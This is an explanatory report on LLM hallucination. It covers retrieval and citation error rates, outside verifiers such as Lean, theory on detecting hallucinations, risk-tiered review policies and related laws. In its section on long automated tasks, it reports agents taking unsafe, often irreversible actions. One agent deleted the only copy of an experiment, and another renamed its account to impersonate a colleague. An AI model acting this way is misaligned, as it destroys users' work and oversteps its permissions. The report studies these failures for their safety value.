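Most ordinary replies contain more than one claim. A model asked for a short biography may be able to give the person's profession correctly but not their date of birth, and the best reply would then include only the profession. Tests that mark a whole reply as correct, wrong or abstained can't measure this kind of partial abstention. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge this, and that their marking doesn't account for hedges such as "I would guess". A user may find "probably 1987, but check" more helpful than a bare date or a refusal, provided that the model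 uses "probably" only when the answer is probable.

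## Can retrieval and outside checks remove the remaining errors?

A model that doesn't know an answer can abstain or look it up. Looking it up works very well for short factual questions. In the experiment by Kalai and colleagues, GPT-5 answered 49% of the SimpleQA questions correctly from memory. *HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) reports that in 2025 a version of GPT-5 that reasons before answering reached 95.1% with web search. About 3% of SimpleQA's answers are probably wrong, so a model with search has almost no room to improve on that test. Longer answers that must be based on particular sources are much harder to get right.

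### What happens when a model looks something up

Retrieval means fetching documents and giving them to the model so that it answers from them. A company that wants a chatbot to answer from its staff handbook first splits the handbook into passages. A separate program turns each passage into a list of numbers, so that passages on similar subjects get similar lists. When an employee asks a question, the program converts it the same way, picks the passages with the closest lists, and adds them to the prompt. The language model still predicts one token after another, but its prompt now includes relevant text.

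With web search, the model makes more of the decisions. It writes a query, reads the short extracts the search engine returns, chooses which pages to open and may search again before it answers.

Errors can enter at every step. Suppose the employee asks how much parental leave the company gives. The search may return last year's policy. Even if it returns the right page, the model may present a figure for one group of staff as applying to everyone. It may also report the figure correctly but add that the leave is fully paid, which the page doesn't mention. Or the page itself may be out of date, in which case a faithful answer repeats the mistake.

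For the answer to be true, all four steps normally have to go right:

$$P(\text{true}) = P(\text{right page})\times P(\text{read correctly})\times P(\text{nothing false added})\times P(\text{page is true}),$$

where each factor is the probability of success given that the earlier steps succeeded. If each is 95%, the product is about 81%. A perfect search engine would raise it only to about 86%, because the other three steps are still there.

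### Answering from a document the model already has

Summarisation tests isolate the reading step, because the model is given the text and doesn't have to retrieve it. Vectara, a company that sells retrieval software, gives each model more than 7,700 articles from fields such as law, medicine and finance, some of them 32,000 tokens long. It instructs the model to use only the information in the passage, to infer nothing, and to keep the summary under a fifth of the original length. Vectara's own detection model then scores each summary from 0 to 1, and a summary that scores below 0.5 counts as a hallucination.

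When Vectara launched this version in late 2025, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small and cheap model, had the lowest hallucination rate, at 3.3%. Gemini 3 Pro, which is far more capable, had a rate of 13.6%, and GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4 were all above 10%. So a more capable model isn't necessarily more faithful to its source. Vectara doesn't explain the ranking, but one possible reason is that stronger models draw more inferences. The prompt forbids these, so even a correct inference can count against the model.

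The percentages are shares of summaries, so a long summary with one unsupported detail counts the same as one that is wrong throughout. They also leave out articles that the model declined to summarise. For this reason, Vectara publishes an answer rate beside them and kept models with an answer rate below 95% out of its top 25. Rates were much higher than on the company's older set of 1,000 articles. They were also higher for long articles and for technical ones, such as a reference manual for an electronic component.

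*Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards*, a 2025 paper by researchers at Vectara and three universities, also reports that models given the relevant text still frequently add unsupported information or contradict the text.

FACTS, a broader set of tests from Google DeepMind (2025), separately measures answers from a supplied document, from memory, from web search and from images. At launch, Gemini 3 Pro came first with an average accuracy of 68.8%, according to *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025). It scored 69.0% with a supplied document and 46.1% on images, so its average for memory and search must have been about 80%. The task was clearly still hard with the source at hand, but because the questions differ between the tests, these scores don't show that documents make a model worse.

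### Answers with citations

Fan and colleagues built HalluHard to test the whole process. It has 950 opening questions on legal cases, medical guidelines, research papers and programming. In one legal question, a mechanic is on trial for assault, and the model has to decide whether a court would admit a witness's testimony that, the night before, the mechanic spoke of leaving to visit his mother in a city 1,000 miles away. After each of the first two replies, another language model writes a follow-up question as the user, so each conversation has three replies. Every question includes an instruction to cite sources for factual claims.

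An automated judge extracts individual claims from the replies and checks whether each cited source exists as described and whether it supports the claim. A claim that fails either check counts as a hallucination. The judge opens the full text of sources, including PDFs, because search extracts are often too short for these checks. For programming, where citations are rare, the judge looks for packages and functions that don't exist, and counts the whole reply as hallucinated if it finds one.

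The table shows the percentage of hallucinated claims (or replies, for programming) for the two models that Fan and colleagues tested both with and without web search.

| | GPT-5.2, no search | GPT-5.2, search | Claude Opus 4.5, no search | Claude Opus 4.5, search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal cases | 33.5 | 35.6 | 44.8 | 33.0 |
| Research papers | 75.3 | 52.6 | 84.0 | 29.6 |
| Medical guidelines | 74.0 | 48.8 | 85.6 | 29.2 |
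| Programming | 32.2 | 15.8 | 25.7 | 29.0 |
| Average | 53.8 | 38.2 | 60.0 | 30.2 |

Search cut Opus's error rate by almost two-thirds for research papers and medical guidelines. It did not lower the rate for GPT-5.2 on legal cases or for Opus on programming, where errors rose slightly, possibly by chance. Even with search, about a third of both models' claims on legal cases failed.

The questions are deliberately hard (half of the research questions come from papers with 5 to 30 citations), and both developers have since released stronger models, so 30% is a poor estimate of how often today's assistants are wrong in ordinary use. The finding about which errors search removes is more lasting. For the research questions, Fan and colleagues report separately how often the source itself was at fault. Subtracting that from the total error rate gives the share of claims that cite a real source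 which doesn't support them.

| | Source missing or wrongly identified | Real source, unsupported claim | All hallucinated claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, no search | 28.1% | 47.2% | 75.3% |
| GPT-5.2, search | 6.4% | 46.2% | 52.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, no search | 38.6% | 45.4% | 84.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, search | 7.0% | 22.6% | 29.6% |

With search, both models mostly stopped inventing papers. GPT-5.2 still misreported real papers at almost exactly the same rate as without search, while Opus did so half as often as before.

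Part of the difference may come from the tools. Many papers are available mainly as PDFs, which the models couldn't open directly from search results. This may have affected GPT-5.2 more, because it cited research papers more often, while Opus relied more on encyclopedias. A model that can read only the abstract of a paper has a real reference but has to guess at the details. In an example from Fan and colleagues, a model correctly cites the paper that introduced SimpleQA but says its questions cover "time-sensitive knowledge", when the paper requires answers that don't change over time. A reader who saw the correct citation and didn't open the paper would probably trust the description.

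Mistakes also persist within a conversation. Depending on the model, 3% to 20% of the incorrect references in the first reply appeared again in later replies, because the model bases those replies partly on its own earlier text.

### Checking the output instead

Better reading would reduce these errors. Another approach leaves the model unchanged and adds a verifier, a check outside the model that accepts or rejects its output. Asking the model the same question twice doesn't count as one, since it can repeat the same mistake.

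How much a verifier helps depends mostly on how often it accepts something wrong. Let $p$ be the probability that an output is correct, $a$ the probability that the verifier accepts a correct output, and $b$ the probability that it accepts a wrong one. Then

$$\text{share of accepted outputs that are wrong}=\frac{(1-p)\,b}{p\,a+(1-p)\,b}.$$

If $b$ is zero, the result is also zero, however bad the model is. A low $a$ only means the system rejects some good outputs, which reduces coverage.

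When the model is usually wrong, a checker with a small $b$ is much less useful than one with a $b$ of zero. Suppose a model finds a correct proof in one attempt out of 100, and we let it make 500 independent attempts. The chance that at least one is correct is $1-0.99^{500}$, or about 99.3%. A checker that accepts every correct proof and no wrong ones will then find a correct proof. If the checker also accepts one in every 100 wrong proofs, about half of the proofs it accepts will be wrong.

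Proof checkers such as Lean achieve a $b$ of zero. Lean is a programming language in which an author writes definitions, a theorem and every step of its proof in a form that a program can check. The checker tests whether each step follows from the rules and from what came before, and it rejects the proof if any step does not, however convincing the argument sounds. Anything it accepts is therefore a true theorem, whether a person or a language model wrote the proof.

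Automatic proof checking has made AI-written mathematics trustworthy in a way that AI-written prose is not. In 2024, Google DeepMind's AlphaProof solved three of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. It wrote its proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step, so readers can accept them without knowing how often AlphaProof makes mistakes.

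A system that shows users only proofs that Lean accepts, and otherwise replies "I don't know", is sound in Imamura's sense, meaning it is never wrong when it answers. Imamura's limit on coverage still applies, so the system will reply "I don't know" to some provable statements.

Lean checks that the proof establishes the formal statement, but not that the statement means what the author intended. Twin primes are pairs of primes that differ by two, such as 11 and 13. The formal version of the claim that there are infinitely many is that for every number $n$ there is some $p$ larger than $n$ such that $p$ and $p+2$ are both prime. If the author types "or" in place of "and", the statement means only that there are infinitely many primes, which Euclid proved. Lean will accept Euclid's proof, and a careless reader will believe that the twin prime conjecture has been proved. A person still has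 to compare the formal statement and its definitions with the intended ones, but that is far less work than checking a long proof. Lean also doesn't check the ordinary sentences around the theorem, so it wouldn't detect a wrong year for the conjecture in the accompanying paper.

### Citations, quotations and code

Most work has no equivalent of Lean, but parts of it have simpler checks. For example, a program can search a database of court decisions for each case that a model cites and reject any it can't find. If the database is complete, no invented case gets through. But the program will still accept a real case that the model has misdescribed, because it checks only whether the case exists.

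Suppose a perfect lookup removed every claim whose source was missing or wrongly identified. Based on the research figures above, the hallucinated share of the remaining claims would be 74% (45.4 out of 61.4) for Opus without search, down from 84%. It would fall from 30% to 24% for Opus with search, and from 53% to 49% for GPT-5.2 with search. Lookup is worth having because it takes little effort and an invented case can do serious damage in court, but search already removes most of the errors that lookup can catch.

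If a model has to quote the passage it relies on, a program can also search the source for those words. This stops invented quotations and shows the reader where to look. But a model can still quote a judge's summary of the losing side's argument as if it were the ruling.

Code allows a bit more checking, because one can run it. Fan and colleagues give the example of `pandas.read_jsonl`, a plausible function name that doesn't exist in the Python library pandas. A program that calls it stops with an error. Invented function calls were more common in their results than invented packages, so checking that the package exists isn't enough. Code that runs may still do the wrong thing, and tests catch this only in the cases they cover.

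Checking whether a real source supports a claim requires reading both. Fan and colleagues tried to automate this with a judge. For each claim, it runs up to five rounds of searches, opens a few of the results, and selects the most relevant passages, up to about 1,500 words, before deciding. They compared it with two postgraduates, who took around ten hours to examine more than 120 claims from ten replies.

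| Agreement with the two annotators' consensus | Source exists as described | Source supports the claim |
|---|---|---|
| HalluHard's judge | 97.0% | 87.9% |
| OpenAI model with web search | 98.0% | 84.9% |
| SAFE, an older method that reads only search extracts | 94.0% | 81.8% |

The judge is good at establishing that a source exists and noticeably worse at deciding what it supports. People find the second task difficult too, since the annotators agreed with each other on only 92.5% of those decisions. Used as a filter, such a judge would catch many misreported sources but miss some, and it would also reject some sound claims. The same judge produced the HalluHard percentages, so they are approximate.

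### Whether a detector can learn to recognise falsehoods

Judges like this one depend on finding a source. A detector trained to recognise hallucinations in general would be more convenient. In *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, Karbasi, Sous and colleagues (2025) study when such a detector is possible, using the kind of game that Kleinberg and Mullainathan used for generation.

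Each possible world on a list is a set of statements that are true in it. An adversary picks one world and reveals its true statements one at a time, so that each eventually appears. The detector can check whether a particular statement is true in a given world on the list and whether the model can output it, but it isn't told which world the adversary picked. After each revealed statement, it must give a verdict on whether the model can output anything false. It succeeds if all its verdicts are correct after some finite number of steps.

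Karbasi and colleagues prove that a detector can succeed on exactly those lists of possible worlds where a learner could work out the actual one. The easy half of the proof starts with a learner that can identify the world. The detector then goes through all possible statements in order, looking for one that the model can output but that is false in that world.

The other half of the argument turns a detector into a learner. The learner goes through the list of worlds and discards any that lack a statement already revealed. This eventually eliminates every world that is missing a true statement, but never one that contains all the true statements plus some extra ones. To eliminate those, the learner treats each remaining world as a model's set of possible outputs and runs the detector on it. If the world has extra statements, the detector must eventually report hallucination. The first world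 on the list that passes both checks is eventually the right one. Since Gold and Angluin showed that such identification is impossible for most interesting lists, detection is impossible for those lists too.

The integer example from the section on true training text shows the problem. Suppose the model can output any integer. While the adversary reveals −5, −4, −3 and so on, the true set could be the integers from −5 upwards, so the detector must eventually say that the model hallucinates. The adversary then reveals −6 and repeats the process, as it did against the learner. In the end the revealed numbers cover all the integers, so the model never hallucinated and the detector was wrong each time it said otherwise.

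(Karbasi and colleagues use a different illustration, in which each world consists of the multiples of some number, and they say that no detector exists for it. That seems to be a slip. The smallest number revealed so far eventually tells the learner which world it is in, so by their own theorem a detector does exist. The theorem itself isn't affected.)

Detection becomes possible when the detector also receives false examples labelled as false. The adversary goes through all possible statements and labels each one true or false. For each statement labelled false, the detector checks whether the model can output it. If the model can, the detector reports that the model hallucinates, and this verdict never needs revising. If the model can't output anything false, the detector never reports a hallucination. The method works for every countable list of worlds. In the integer example, one label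 saying that −6 is false is enough to show that the model hallucinates.

Karbasi and colleagues take this as theoretical support for training on human feedback. The experiments they review also support using labels. Azaria and Mitchell, for instance, trained a detector on a model's internal activity while it processed sentences labelled true or false. The detector did much better than methods based on the model's output probabilities.

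But the successful strategy in the proof detects an error only after someone has labelled the exact statement that the model gets wrong, so it doesn't learn to recognise falsehood. In this it resembles the rote memoriser that Suzuki and colleagues used to show that errors can be made rare. It can never establish with certainty that a model is free of hallucinations, since the false statement may not have come up yet. Its verdict also applies to the model as a whole, whereas a user wants to know whether a particular answer is correct. Karbasi and colleagues leave open how many false examples a detector needs and what happens if some labels are wrong, which are the questions that matter most to anyone building one.

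A detector can learn from labelled examples to spot unsupported additions to a summary, because it can compare the summary with the source document. But to check an arbitrary fact such as a birthday, it has to look the fact up in a record.

### Which errors have no verifier

Outside checks can reliably remove errors from a model's output when the correct answer follows from fixed rules or appears in a complete record. Each check guarantees only the property it tests.

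| Output | Outside check | What can still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Formal proof | Proof checker | The theorem may not be the one intended |
| Name of a case, paper or software package | Database lookup | The item may not say or do what the model claims |
| Quotation | Text search in the source | The context may change its meaning |
| Program | Running it against tests | It may fail on cases that nobody tested |
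| Claim about what a source says | Trained judge or a careful reader | The judge or reader may be mistaken |
| Fact without a reliable record | None | The fact itself |
| Interpretation or advice | None that settles it | The judgement itself |

A single document usually contains several kinds of claims, some easier to check than others. In a legal memo, software can confirm that every case exists and that every quotation appears in it, and a trained evaluator can flag some of the places where a case doesn't support the sentence that cites it. But competent lawyers may disagree about whether a court would apply those cases to the client, and no database holds the answer. Similarly, a chatbot that tells a patient to stop taking a drug may cite a real guideline and quote it exactly, yet give the wrong advice because it doesn't know the patient has kidney disease.

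## How does a risk-tiered policy decide who may use an output, and when?

Some hallucinations get past every automatic check, including the most consequential ones, such as wrong advice to stop taking a drug. People who use models today can either wait for better ones or accept that some outputs will be wrong and control how outputs are used, so that errors are less likely to cause harm.

*Hallucination Detection and Mitigation in Large Language Models* (2026), which discusses the use of models in banking, aims to manage the risk of hallucinations rather than eliminate them. Răduță, Velicu and colleagues (2026), who work for a company that sells AI software to regulated firms, do the same in *Zero Hallucination, by Construction*. They compare the task to safety engineering, where designers accept that a component may fail and make sure that a failure does little damage. Both papers also treat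 hallucination as unavoidable in any language model, which the proofs don't establish. But the case for managing errors only requires that current models still make some.

### From an error to a harm

An error does harm only if someone acts on it, so the expected harm from a use is

$$\text{expected harm} = N \times e \times m \times S,$$

where $N$ is the number of uses, $e$ the error rate, $m$ the chance that an error goes unnoticed, and $S$ the average severity of an unnoticed error. This expands the usual definition of risk as probability times severity, which Tong, Cortês and colleagues (2025) adopt in *A First-Principles Based Risk Assessment Framework and the IEEE P3396 Standard*.

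Because the factors multiply, halving any one of them halves the harm, and a policy can set a separate rule for each. An organisation can limit $N$ by trying a system on a hundred cases before using it on a hundred thousand. It can lower $e$ by requiring answers to come from approved documents, with citations. It can lower $S$ by forbidding irreversible uses, or by adding a delay during which someone can cancel the action.

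To lower $m$, the policy can require a reviewer who knows the subject. In an example from Nature's *AI hallucinations can’t be stopped* (2025), a user tells a chatbot that helium is the lightest and most abundant element in the universe and asks whether this is true. The chatbot says it is, although the right answer is hydrogen. This user can't catch the chatbot's error because they made the same error in their question.

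The formula can mislead if $S$ is the average severity of all errors, including the ones that reviewers catch. A reviewer who corrects every misspelt name and misses every wrong dose may have a high catch rate but prevent almost no harm.

### Three tiers

A simple policy sorts uses into three tiers.

| | Free use | Use after review | No use |
|---|---|---|---|
| When it applies | Errors are cheap and easy to reverse | Errors are costly, but a qualified person can find most of them in time | The errors that review would miss could do grave or permanent harm |
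| Who may act on the output | Whoever asked for it | A named person with the expertise to judge it | Nobody |
| At what stage | At once | After that person approves it | Never: a professional does the task by other means |
| After which check | The user's own reading | Comparison with the sources, plus any automatic checks | None is sufficient |

The City and County of San Francisco's *San Francisco Generative AI Guidelines* have a similar structure. City staff may use approved tools to draft internal emails or summarise meetings if they know the content well enough to spot errors. They need deep expertise in the subject to use the tools for public-facing text or to help decide who is eligible for a service. They may not use AI to make decisions without expert review, and may not rely on it at all to review legal questions.

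Leiden University's *Working with GenAI within FGGA* (2026), a policy for one of its faculties, sorts uses by traffic-light colour. Green covers content that is easy to review and doesn't need to be accurate. Orange applies where checking the model's work takes less effort than doing the work oneself. This condition is sensible, because a reviewer who has to redo the whole task to check the output gains nothing from the model. Red includes autonomous high-stakes financial and legal decisions.

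Medical proposals put more weight on who is responsible. The framework in *A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework* (2026) has a middle tier for uses that influence care indirectly, such as summarising records for a clinician, and requires a person to verify the output before any clinical use. *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (2025) notes that rules around the world already require a licensed professional to remain accountable for safety-critical decisions about patients.

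### A thousand answers

Suppose a model gives 1,000 answers, 20 of them (2%) are wrong, and reviewers catch 70% of the errors. The reviewers would catch 14 wrong answers and miss 6. The 70% is an assumed figure; a later section covers measured rates.

Whether six is acceptable depends on what people do with the answers. The table compares three tasks, using minutes of work as a crude common unit for time and harm. In each task, the model saves 5 minutes per answer and a review takes 2 minutes. The harm figures are invented.

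| Minutes per 1,000 answers | Internal draft | Published summary | Drug dose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm from one unnoticed error | 10 | 300 | 10,000 |
| Time saved by the model | 5,000 | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| Net benefit without review (20 errors) | 4,800 | −1,000 | −195,000 |
| Net benefit with review (6 errors) | 2,940 | 1,200 | −57,000 |
| Best choice | Free use | Use after review | No use |

Whether review is worth the time is a separate question from whether a reviewed output is safe enough to use. Reviewing the drafts would take 2,000 minutes and prevent 140 minutes of harm, so it isn't worthwhile. Reviewing the doses would take the same time and prevent 140,000 minutes of harm, so it is well worth doing, but the hospital would still be far better off not using the model.

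Adding reviewers doesn't make the model practical for the dosing task. If a second reviewer independently caught 70% of the remaining errors, 1.8 would get through, and a third reviewer would reduce that to 0.54. But three reviews of every answer would take 6,000 minutes, which is more time than the model saves. Errors may also fall more slowly than this. Răduță and colleagues point out that the miss rates of separate checks can be multiplied together only if the checks have different blind spots, and that an AI judge tends to share the blind spots of the model it judges.

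"No use" here applies only to the model's own figure for the dose. An ordinary program can calculate the dose from a fixed formula, and the model could still help draft the letter explaining it. *From Black-Box Confidence to Measurable Trust in Clinical AI* (2026) similarly finds models useful for drafting and summarising but not reliable enough to make high-stakes clinical decisions on their own.

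### When review is worth its cost

Lonkar (2026), in *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition*, gives the general rule. Let $q$ be the probability that an output is right, $c$ the cost of reviewing it, and $r$ the probability that it is still wrong after review. Accepting the output unreviewed has an expected cost of $(1-q)S$, while reviewing it costs $c+rS$. Review is therefore cheaper when

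$$q < 1 - r - \frac{c}{S}.$$

In the example, $q$ is 0.98, $r$ is 0.006 and $c$ is 2 minutes, so reviewing outputs saves time compared with using them unreviewed if an unnoticed error wastes more than about 143 minutes. At 500 minutes, use with review stops being worthwhile because the six missed errors cancel the remaining 3,000 minutes of savings. These two thresholds separate the tiers. If the model made a tenth as many errors and nothing else changed, both would rise tenfold, so an organisation should expect to move tasks between tiers as models improve.

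A better model doesn't necessarily make reviewed work more accurate. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) models a reviewer who chooses how long to check. Suppose an error takes 5 minutes on average to find, 10 minutes to repair, and 600 minutes to deal with if it gets through. Checking then saves time only while more than about 0.85% of drafts contain an error. As long as the model's error rate is above that level, a reviewer who minimises total time responds to a better model by checking less, and about 0.85% of drafts still contain an error after review. Making errors easier to find lowers that figure, so a policy has good reason to require sources and tests even when the model is already accurate.

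Often there isn't enough time to review everything. Ahuja (2026), in *The Checking Problem*, tested four models on six document tasks typical of financial firms. When the tool gave no indication of its confidence, reviewers had to check all of its output. When it had to cite sources and state its confidence, they could check only the least confident 49%, and the remaining errors stayed within a 1% limit in 17 of 20 configurations. But for summaries of real company filings, stated confidence was barely better than chance at separating right claims from wrong ones (0.52, where 0.5 is chance). Reviewers can safely skip confident answers only after someone has tested the confidence scores on that kind of task.

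Park, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Is Not Review Value*, argue that reviewers should prioritise answers by more than the probability of error. They multiply that probability by how easily a reviewer could fix the answer and by the severity of the error, then divide by the cost of review. In a test with 720 answers, half of them wrong, and time to review one in five, this ranking lowered the share of wrong answers left uncorrected from 88% to 72%. It did so by favouring simple numerical slips, and more of the severe errors went unreviewed. The test gave no credit for blocking an answer that the reviewer couldn't repair. Blocking a wrong answer is often enough in a hospital, so severity should count for more there than ease of repair.

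### Long automated tasks

So far each answer has gone to a person. Models also work as agents, which take many actions in a row, such as editing files and running commands, and use the result of each to choose the next. If each step has a 1% chance of an error and the steps are independent, the chance of at least one error in 100 steps is

$$1 - 0.99^{100} \approx 63\%.$$

At 99% accuracy per step, an error is more likely than not by step 69. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) stresses that the same arithmetic makes small improvements valuable. At 99.9% accuracy per step, an agent can go about 690 steps before the chance of an error reaches one half.

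The steps in a real agent run aren't independent, because errors cluster. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, 2026) studied 2,518 agent runs with human-labelled mistakes. In software engineering, an agent's next step was wrong 3.0% of the time after a correct step and 40.4% of the time after a wrong one. If those two rates held throughout, about 5% of 100-step runs would contain no errors, compared with less than 1% if the same number of errors were spread at random. This fits the conclusion of *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on long tasks, that runs tend to go either well or catastrophically wrong, and that nobody can yet reliably predict which.

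An error along the way needn't ruin the result. In the same study, software agents still solved the task in 72% of the runs where they made a mistake, because failing tests exposed it. Agents operating a computer, which got less useful feedback, recovered in only 19%. Checking every step can also keep errors from accumulating. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) describes a system that solved a 20-disk puzzle in over a million steps by sampling several answers at each step and taking a vote. Even one error per million steps would have given it a less than even chance of finishing without a mistake. Voting worked on this puzzle because the samples' mistakes were mostly unrelated, so it wouldn't correct a false claim that every sample repeats.

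Checking the final result can't undo actions taken along the way. Rahman and colleagues found 65 unsafe actions. 75% were irreversible, and some occurred in runs that the benchmark scored as solved. In one, an agent ran out of disk space and deleted the only copy of a long-running experiment. A simple text search missed 77% of the unsafe actions.

Restoring an earlier state doesn't always help either. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that had to ask a colleague called Alex Turner where some files were. The agent renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else, and spent 81 turns waiting for a reply. Restoring the agent's memory would leave the account renamed. According to a language model's annotations of 95 failed runs, restoring the agent's own state would have been enough in only 35.

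A tiered policy for agents should apply to individual actions. An agent might be allowed to read files freely, send a message outside the organisation only after a person approves it, and delete only what has been backed up. These permissions work even when nobody notices that the agent has made a mistake.

### A risk budget for each question

A tier covers a whole class of uses, but some questions within it are much harder for the model than others. Mohandas (2026), in *Chance-Constrained Inference for Hallucination Risk Control in Large Language Models*, proposes giving each question $x$ its own risk budget $\epsilon(x)$. This is the largest acceptable share of invalid answers if the model answered the same question repeatedly. A drafting question might get a budget of 5%, and a question about a dose might get 0.01%.

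The system has the model answer the question repeatedly, and an automatic verifier marks each answer valid or invalid. After $n$ answers, let $\hat R_n$ be the share marked invalid. The system adds a margin for luck,

$$r_n=\sqrt{\frac{\ln\left(2\log_2(2n)/\delta\right)}{2n}},$$

where $\delta$ is the accepted chance of a wrong verdict, for example 5%. Then there are three possibilities:

- If $\hat R_n + r_n \le \epsilon(x)$, the question is feasible, and the system generates a fresh answer and shows it to the user.
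- If $\hat R_n - r_n > \epsilon(x)$, the question is infeasible, and the system abstains.
- Otherwise it samples again. If it reaches its sampling limit without a verdict, the question is undecided and the system abstains.

The margin is wide enough to hold for all $n$ at once, so the system can stop as soon as the evidence is sufficient.

This differs from setting a threshold on the model's stated confidence. Mohandas gives the example of a model that hallucinates 10% of the time and is equally confident whether it is right or wrong. No confidence threshold can get its error rate below 10%, but repeated sampling with a good verifier would show that its hallucination rate on the question exceeds a 5% budget.

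Mohandas tested the method on a Llama model with 70 billion parameters and a budget of 40%. The system answered all the easy questions, half of the medium ones and none of the hard ones, which included questions about future events. The verifier found nothing wrong with the answers the system released.

A budget of 40% is far too loose for anything important, and smaller budgets require many more samples. Even if every sampled answer is valid, the formula requires 17 samples to meet a 40% budget and about 32,000 to meet a 1% budget. (Mohandas reports an average of 9.3 samples for the easy questions, fewer than the formula allows, so the experiment seems not to have followed it exactly.) Much of the sampling requirement comes from the cautious margin. With a sample size fixed in advance, 299 valid answers in a row would show with 95% confidence that the rate of invalid answers is below 1%,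 although that is still a lot of sampling for one question.

The verifier is a bigger problem. If the model gives the same false answer every time and the verifier accepts it, the system will certify the question as safe. If the verifier is reliable, it would be simpler to run it on the one answer the user is about to see. Mohandas acknowledges that automatic verifiers may be imperfect for open-ended questions. For now, the method is more useful for stating precisely what a tier should guarantee than for enforcing that guarantee where the stakes are high.

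### Objections to tiers

The most obvious objection to a risk-tiered policy is that nobody knows the error rates it relies on. A hospital can't look up a model's error rate on its own patients' questions, and a benchmark score is a poor substitute.

Auditing a sample of answers can put an upper bound on the error rate, but a clean sample doesn't show that the rate is zero. If $n$ independent answers contain no errors, the error rate is below $1-0.05^{1/n}$, or roughly $3/n$, with 95% confidence. A hundred clean answers are therefore compatible with an error rate of almost 3%. Lonkar calculates that showing a rate below 0.1% takes about 2,995 clean cases, and more if many of them resemble one another. Audits also go out of date because, as Zhou (2026) notes in *Risk-Based Test Framework for LLM Features in Regulated Software*, a system's behaviour can change when the provider updates the model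 or somebody edits the prompt or the documents it retrieves.

The objection is right that a precise calculation is often impossible, but a policy can still guide decisions without one. It can sort uses by severity and reversibility, which people can usually judge better than error rates, and keep a dangerous use restricted until someone has done the audit. It also makes sense to err on the side of caution, because in Lijo's figures underestimating the error rate wastes more time than overestimating it. A reviewer who thinks the model errs a tenth as often as it does saves 12 minutes of checking per task but loses 33.5 minutes overall, while one who thinks it errs ten times as often as it does loses only 7. Lijo also tested the effect of underestimating errors on an AI reviewer that checked briefs containing nine figures from company filings. When told that errors were ten times rarer than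 they were, it checked seven fewer figures and let a wrong one through in 22.5% of briefs, compared with none when it was given the true rate.

Another objection is that stakes vary within a single area of use. Tong and colleagues relay the criticism that tiers based on broad areas such as education restrict harmless uses and miss dangerous ones. They prefer to classify each output by what it does. A factual statement can mislead, a recommendation can lead somebody to act, and a command or password can take effect without a human decision. They would have users verify critical facts. They say the organisation deploying the system should add human oversight for recommendations in fields such as medicine, and strictly limit what the system can do when it issues commands.

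Errors on the same page can differ greatly in severity. Lonkar gives the example of a bank statement that shows a payroll payment of 480,000 in parentheses, meaning it is negative. A system that drops the sign turns money paid out into money received, while a wrong letter in the description next to it hardly matters. Lonkar therefore sets a separate limit for each critical kind of error, so that good spelling can't make up for wrong signs.

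But finer categories take more work to apply, and they don't stop people from changing their minds about what an output is for. A doctor may ask for a summary of a patient's notes to write a letter, then use the same summary to choose a dose. The check has to depend on each use, so the summary needs a stricter one when it affects treatment. Software can enforce part of this. Zhou recommends that an assistant built to answer questions about a clinical research platform refuse or redirect requests for a diagnosis.

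The objection about access is harder to answer. A rule that only a qualified person may act on a medical or legal answer depends on such a person being available. For someone who can't reach or afford one, the alternative may be no advice, and the harm formula doesn't count the harm of going without it.

Whether anyone else can do the task can change which tier is right. Suppose each unnoticed error in the same 1,000 answers loses people 1,000 minutes. Where professionals can do the task instead, the answers belong under "no use", because 1,000 minutes is above the 500-minute boundary. But if nobody else can help, and each person loses 100 minutes on average by going without an answer, then 100,000 minutes are lost by withholding all the answers, compared with 20,000 by giving them out unreviewed.

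A policy should therefore compare the model with the help that people would otherwise get. Some restrictions are still justified, because people without professional help are also less likely to notice a mistake, and a wrong dose can kill them. A policy could let anyone ask which symptoms need urgent care, for example, but withhold doses. It could also accept reviewers other than doctors. *MAM-AI* (2026) describes a medical assistant for nurses and midwives in Zanzibar that retrieves documents and runs on the user's device. Nurses and midwives can use their clinical training to judge an answer when no doctor is there to approve it.

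## Which laws, professional rules and provider terms already restrict use by risk?

Laws, court rules and contracts already limit who may use a model's output, for what purpose, and what checks must come first. Some deal directly with false outputs, while others are meant to prevent discrimination, data leaks or unlicensed practice and limit the harm from hallucinations only as a side effect. The table compares eight examples.

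| Rule | Who may use the output | For what | After which check |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk uses (from December 2027) | Organisations with trained overseers | Listed uses, such as marking exams or deciding benefits | Oversight by someone who can override the system |
| US exemption for clinical software | Health professionals | Recommendations on diagnosis or treatment | The professional must be able to review the basis |
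| Illinois therapy law | Licensed therapists | Treatment plans and recommendations | The therapist's review and approval |
| US federal court filings | Whoever signs the filing | Claims about law and fact | A reasonable inquiry |
| OpenAI's usage policies | Anyone, if a licensed professional is involved | Tailored advice that requires a licence | "Appropriate involvement" |
| Anthropic's usage policy | Businesses that advise consumers | Legal, medical, financial and similar advice | A qualified professional's review before release |
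| Oregon's state policy | State staff | Approved uses | A responsible person confirms that the output is correct |
| California's risk form | State staff | Moderate- and high-risk systems | Human verification of accuracy |

### The EU AI Act

The AI Act, the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence, has four levels of risk, according to the European Commission's *AI Act* page. The Act bans nine practices, such as social scoring, and imposes detailed duties on high-risk systems. For some other systems it requires only transparency, such as telling people that they are talking to a machine, and it sets no rules for the rest.

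The EU AI Act classifies a system as high-risk based on its intended use, not how often it is wrong. The list in Annex III includes marking exams, filtering job applications, deciding who is eligible for public benefits, scoring credit, sorting emergency calls and helping judges apply the law to a case. AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, can qualify by a separate route. Legal advice to consumers isn't on the list, so a chatbot that advises tenants on eviction isn't high-risk on that ground, even though a wrong answer could lead to a tenant losing their home.

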